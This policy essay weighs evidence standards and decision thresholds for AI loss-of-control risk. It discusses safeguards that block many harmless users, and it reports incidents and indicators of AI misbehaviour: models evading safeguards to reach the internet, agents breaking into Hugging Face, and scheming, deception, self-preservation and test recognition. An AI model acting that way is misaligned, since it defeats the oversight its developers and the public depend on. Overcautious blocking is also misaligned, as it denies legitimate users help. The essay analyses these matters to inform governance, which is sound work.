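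*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is essential but objects to demanding too much of it before regulating. A high standard of proof favors inaction, because not regulating usually requires no proof. It also favors acting on familiar, easily measured risks over new or diffuse ones. Companies control much of the relevant information, so public evidence may be lacking only because outsiders have been unable to look. The paper points to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was not settled.

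These histories show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but as in Grabo's cases, the danger proved real. AI has had at least one apparent false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and may have been reasonable given what the company knew, but a list of ignored warnings would omit false alarms like this one.

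The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, because both want rules that produce evidence. Casper and his coauthors set out 15 goals for such rules. They think a government should not have to prove that AI is dangerous before requiring companies to report incidents or let outsiders test their models. They are right, because the government needs those reports and tests to find out whether AI is dangerous, just as it needs reconnaissance flights to find out whether missiles are there.

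The remaining dispute is over what companies may do while the investigation continues. Bommasani and colleagues' emphasis on evidence is most persuasive against expensive or permanent restrictions, which could suppress useful work to prevent a danger that never materializes. The reply to them is strongest when delay would remove the chance to act, as it would if a developer published a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download in the meantime. Neither argument supports a single standard of proof for every rule.

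### What wrongly restricting AI costs

Restrictions on AI mostly affect people who mean no harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants help with a weapon, and a classifier stops 99 percent of these users but wrongly stops 1 percent of everyone else. It will stop about 1,000 harmless users for each dangerous one. Preventing an epidemic may justify the loss to those harmless users.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a practical example. It switched to a less capable model when its safeguards detected a risky subject. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes caught harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in testing. The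 update would make it easier to get help with laboratory results, symptoms and ordinary biology lessons. If it let no additional dangerous requests through, at least about 85 percent of the earlier biology-related switches in testing were false alarms.

For most of those users, the harm was a worse answer, but restrictions can also reduce safety. Repairing a security flaw requires many of the same skills as exploiting it. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. If criminals have a comparable model, a precaution that slows defenders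 may leave everyone less safe.

AI companies can avoid blocking some legitimate work by checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of protection. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Applicants therefore bear a burden of proof. A large hospital can probably meet it more easily than an independent researcher or a small laboratory, even if their work is equally harmless.

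Wider restrictions could delay medicines, raise prices, or leave the market to a few companies that can afford the paperwork. These losses are hard to see because nobody can name the patient a drug would have saved had it been discovered a year earlier. Drug regulation shows that a burden on developers can prevent one kind of harm while adding another. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this more than halved the number of new drugs. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

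A precaution adopted on weak evidence should be easier to lift than one adopted on strong evidence. The agency or company that imposes the precaution can set a review date, publish how many harmless requests it blocks, and say what test result would end it. Developers could then get the rule relaxed by producing evidence, which gives them a reason to run the tests. At the review, regulators should have to explain why they still need the restriction. Otherwise, a company that can never prove a complete absence of danger would remain under it forever.

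## How a threshold for acting on AI risk could be set

Rules for AI companies mostly describe AI abilities that call for stronger safeguards. They seldom state how likely a disaster must be to justify a particular precaution. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, comes close to setting such a threshold. It applies the methods of warning intelligence to *loss of control*, in which the people running an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. It argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

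That may be more than enough to justify extra tests, but far too little to justify halting AI development. To choose between them, a government or company has to work out the same quantities as for an attack: the probability of the harm (p), the loss it would cause (L), the cost of each response (C) and the share of the loss that each response would avoid (q).

### The harm and its signs

Analysts must define the harm before they can estimate its probability. People in the field often exchange figures for *p(doom)*, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some use the term to mean human extinction while others include lesser disasters. Two people can therefore give the same figure for different outcomes.

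In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more specific warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning includes a mechanism, a rough date and a rough cost, but it describes only what a swarm could do, so a year without a takeover would not refute it. To be a forecast, it would also have to include how likely the takeover is.

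The worked example here uses a larger harm: before the end of 2030, AI agents escape their developer's control and do $10 trillion of damage before anyone contains them.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behavior only in experiments. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across products. At level 4, incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm, and at level 5, the controls have failed.

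The levels are a sensible way to record what has already happened, but they don't measure how likely a disaster is. All seven indicators have already appeared in both experiments and products. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 percent, and testers find deceptive behavior 90 percent of the time if a disaster is coming and 60 percent of the time if none is. Finding it raises the chance only to about 7 percent. An agent secretly copying itself to outside computers during ordinary use might be thirty times as likely if a disaster were coming as if none were, and seeing this would raise the chance from 5 percent to about 61 percent. An indicator list is much more useful if it includes estimates of how often each sign appears when no disaster is coming.

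### How AI differs from an army on the border

Analysts who watched the Soviet army could study how earlier wars had begun, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that would show which signs came first, or how often the same signs appeared and no catastrophe followed.

Loss of control over AI may also lack a clear starting moment like the hour when troops cross a border. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people and finally acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. Betts noticed that leaders can dismiss each small rise in danger, and a gradual loss of control would give them many chances to do so. It would also leave no obvious deadline for a decision, so leaders would have to set their own, for example by requiring a decision before each large training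 run.

A country that suffers a surprise attack usually survives to hold an inquiry and change its methods. An AI disaster might leave no such opportunity, so officials can't count on finding the right threshold by trial and error.

Models may also recognize tests. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 10 percent, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if half of the models it would have caught recognize the test and behave well, it catches only 45 percent, and the chance after a pass is nearly 6 percent. An attacking army can also deceive, but as Grabo noted, it eventually has to move real troops.

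The people warning about AI are often the people building it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds that open sources such as procurement records and company filings can help outsiders detect loss of control. But some of the most telling signs, such as whether a system's advice still matches what its commanders intend, are visible only inside the institution using it. Developers have a reason to play down dangers that would delay a product, but they may also gain from exaggerating its power or from rules that burden smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. A warning deserves more weight when the company giving it also makes a substantial sacrifice.

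### Pricing the responses

The example has four responses, each added to the ones above it in the table. All the figures are invented. Costs and savings are in billions of dollars, so L is 10,000.

| Response | Added cost | Added share of loss avoided | Added saving if the harm comes | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 1 | 0.05 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Restricted release | 10 | 0.05 | 500 | 2% |
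| One-year delay in training | 80 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Halt | 900 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 30% |

The thresholds depend heavily on the harm chosen. If the harm were a $500 billion internet takeover, within the range Amodei described, every threshold would be twenty times as high. Testing would be worthwhile above 4 percent, restricted release above 40 percent and a one-year delay above 80 percent. A halt would never be worth its cost.

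How much the United States would lose by slowing down is also disputed. Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests that a long delay could erase their lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the American advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. On this view, the United States might lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. The argument is weaker if export controls fail or if China can pool its computers and the United States can't, two objections that Parrack considers.

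Another problem for a company acting alone is that its rivals may continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if another company does. If stopping only handed the lead to another company, the chance of disaster would double from 20 to 40 percent. In the formula, q would be negative, so no estimate of the danger could justify stopping alone. But any company can believe that it is the careful one, so an outsider should want evidence. The argument also doesn't apply to a halt that binds all the companies.

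### Putting in the experts' estimates

The best-known estimates of p concern human extinction or something comparable, often by 2100, so they don't match the harm or date in the example. But they show how much the decision depends on whom a leader believes.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects individual guesses, from 0 percent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50 for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100 for Roman Yampolskiy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) cites a late 2022 tournament in which the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent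 among "superforecasters," people with strong records of predicting other events.

| Estimate | p | Largest worthwhile response |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 0% | None |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.38% | More testing |
| Tournament AI experts' median | 3% | Restricted release |
| 2023 survey median | 5% | One-year delay |
| 2023 survey mean | 16.2% | One-year delay |
| Hinton | About 50% | Halt |
| Yampolskiy | Almost 100% | Halt |

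Anyone whose estimate falls between 4 and 30 percent should favor the one-year delay but not the halt, so disagreements within that range don't affect the decision. The smaller disagreement between 3 and 5 percent does, because it determines whether to delay training at all.

Estimates of AI risk also depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before the discussion began. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be more worried than most, and the two surveys also differed in wording and date.

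The estimate has to assume that nobody adds the responses in the table, since otherwise a leader would count their benefit twice. This assumption is harder to apply to AI than to an attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what developers do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that companies work on controlling their models as an ordinary part of making a good product, so a world without precautions is hard to imagine. Forecasters can avoid this difficulty by estimating the risk under the companies' current plans, then again with each response added.

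### Are the probabilities worth using?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from thousands of earlier ones, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable group of events or theory behind it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Those in the tournament differed enormously, and few changed their minds after months of argument. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the published chart.

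A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle whether to trust their estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet an observer using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

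They also argue, on political grounds, that a government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that a guess nobody can explain is a weak one. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. They would still accept policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but not limits on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

The usual reply, as with the costs of an alert, is that a decision made without a number still implies one. With the example's figures, an official who rejects a one-year delay is acting as if the chance of the harm were below 4 percent, or as if the delay would cost more or help less than in the table. Another reader of the essay points out that uncertainty "cuts both ways," because if nobody can forecast AI risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

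A leader who can't choose between 0.38 and 16.2 percent can compare the losses from each mistake. Delaying training for a year when the lower figure is right loses about 72, while failing to delay when the higher one is right loses about 244. A leader who gives the two figures equal weight gets an average of about 8 percent and should order the delay. But averaging lets a few extreme estimates decide the matter. If one forecaster says 99 percent and 23 say zero, the average is above 4 percent, which is enough to justify the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a forecaster should have to explain the estimate before anyone halts an industry because of it.

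*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking for more than a probability. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. Only one face in six is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the *Belief* in a star is one in six. Up to four faces could have one, so its *Plausibility* is four in six. Someone judging only from the three visible faces would estimate the probability at one in three. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much is unknown.

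Lohn applies this to a study in which a "skeptical" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a "concerned" group put it at 25 percent. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, as low as 0.05 percent, if the skeptics think they have strong evidence against it and the concerned group thinks almost everything is unknown. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

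The answers would help a leader decide what to investigate, but the leader would still need a working estimate of p. If a danger has a Belief of 0.05 percent and a Plausibility near 100 percent, its Belief is below every threshold in the table and its Plausibility is above them all.

The dispute matters least for testing, the cheapest response, which is worthwhile in the example if the estimated risk of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. Testing also catches ordinary faults, so it may be worth the money even if that risk is zero. The dispute matters most for the halt, which is worthwhile only if the estimate exceeds 30 percent, and nobody can check that estimate against experience.

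### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its *alignment*, meaning how well the model behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

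Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it gains less time than that. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is small because other research that makes models more capable continues while the training run waits.

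This can determine whether a delay is worth its cost. Suppose the delay costs Anthropic $1 billion, and each day gained is worth 1/365 of the benefit of the one-year delay in the earlier table.

| What the six weeks achieve | Saving if the harm comes | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities arrive 42 days later | 230 | 0.4% |
| They arrive 2.5 days later | 14 | 7% |
| They arrive 2.5 days later, and better security and alignment avoid 1% of the loss | 114 | 0.9% |

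If the only benefit is two and a half days, the threshold is about 17 times as high as it would be if every calendar day of the delay counted, and a delay costing $20 billion would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. But Anthropic said it was delaying mainly to improve security and alignment, so q should include those improvements too. Even a modest improvement could matter more than the days gained, as in the last row. To judge the delay, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic fixed by January.

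An outsider would also need to know what the company gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, it would have given up little. Someone replied that faking a pause so publicly would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

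Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

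Stronger measures gain more time but have greater drawbacks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of companies' computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They doubt that a year alone would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up longer-lasting rules.

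These estimates come from the same small group of researchers or rely on its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, the explanation for the small effects is plausible. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment, and the six-week delay and the 14-day wait are both much shorter than that.

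Some critics object to moderate slowdowns altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where going slightly slower doesn't remove the danger. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's idea of good practice still "woefully inadequate." If they are right, the 14-day wait has a very small q, but that is no argument against a measure that costs almost nothing. Lifland, who also wants much more, sees some value in Anthropic practicing the method.

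### Have earlier alarms cost credibility?

There is little direct evidence that past warnings about AI have produced a cry-wolf effect. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to a cause, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as close to science fiction. Both observations suggest that many people discount the warnings, but they don't show that these people once believed the warnings and stopped because of false alarms.

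In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The companies didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense then. He says nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. This is an objection to q in the formula, and it doesn't depend on the danger having failed to appear. By 2026 he was calling for a slowdown himself, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that pressure for one had grown after models appeared to evade human instructions. The earlier alarm evidently didn't prevent later calls for a slowdown.

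A few years without an AI catastrophe shouldn't change anyone's mind much, just as Israel's quiet summer before the October war of 1973 shouldn't have. Someone who began by equally trusting forecasts of a 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over that period should be only about 52 percent confident in the lower forecast at the end of it.

Minor incidents may be a greater problem, because people can read them as either alarming or reassuring. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took more than 17,000 actions before the company contained them, and that OpenAI didn't realize for several days that its own agents were responsible. It notes that such incidents are easy to dismiss because nobody suffered serious harm. A useful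 warning after one of them would describe what the agents did and what stopped them, without predicting that the next incident will be a disaster.

### Deciding in advance who acts, and until when

Governments have been slow to prepare for such warnings. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) found gaps in their ability to detect a loss of control early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that evidence of an acute risk of catastrophe might trigger a halt, but leaves open which events should count as warnings and how governments should respond. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported on a meeting of experts and members of Congress about warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, those worth taking whatever happens.

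The former agency head proposes a more definite arrangement. Every week, a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, then write a classified assessment with evidence for and against the most plausible dangers. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more government testing, start an emergency response and take the gravest risks to the president. Naming one official is the best part of the plan, since a warning that goes to everyone may leave nobody responsible for answering it. The council would also ask for "the most dangerous plausible story" consistent with the signs. This is a good way to find neglected dangers, but the assessment should include how likely each story is, or it will become worst-case analysis. Because the companies would supply much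 of the information, the council would also need people who can check it. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

Amodei also wants rules that block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to plans that stop a company only when outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He compares them to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so pressure to continue could lead auditors to approve weak cases.

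Setting the trigger below the threshold partly solves the braking problem. Suppose a one-year delay is worthwhile once the estimated risk exceeds 4 percent, but the estimate doubles every three months and companies need three months to carry out an order to delay. Officials should give the order at 2 percent. If they wait until 4 percent, the estimated risk will reach 8 percent before the delay begins.

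A waiting period avoids the need to estimate the risk each time. A company waits until a fixed date after training any model much more capable than the last one. This rule is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones. For a larger measure, such as the one-year delay, somebody has to decide whether the danger justifies it.

In the example, officials could settle the terms before the next large training run. Embedded evaluators would report the agreed indications, and a panel of forecasters from outside the companies would publish its estimate and reasons every three months. If the estimate reached 2 percent, one named official would have to order the delay or explain in writing why not. The delay would end after a year, or sooner if the evaluators confirmed specific improvements in security and alignment and the estimate fell below 1 percent.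 To extend it, the official would have to make the case again with current evidence.
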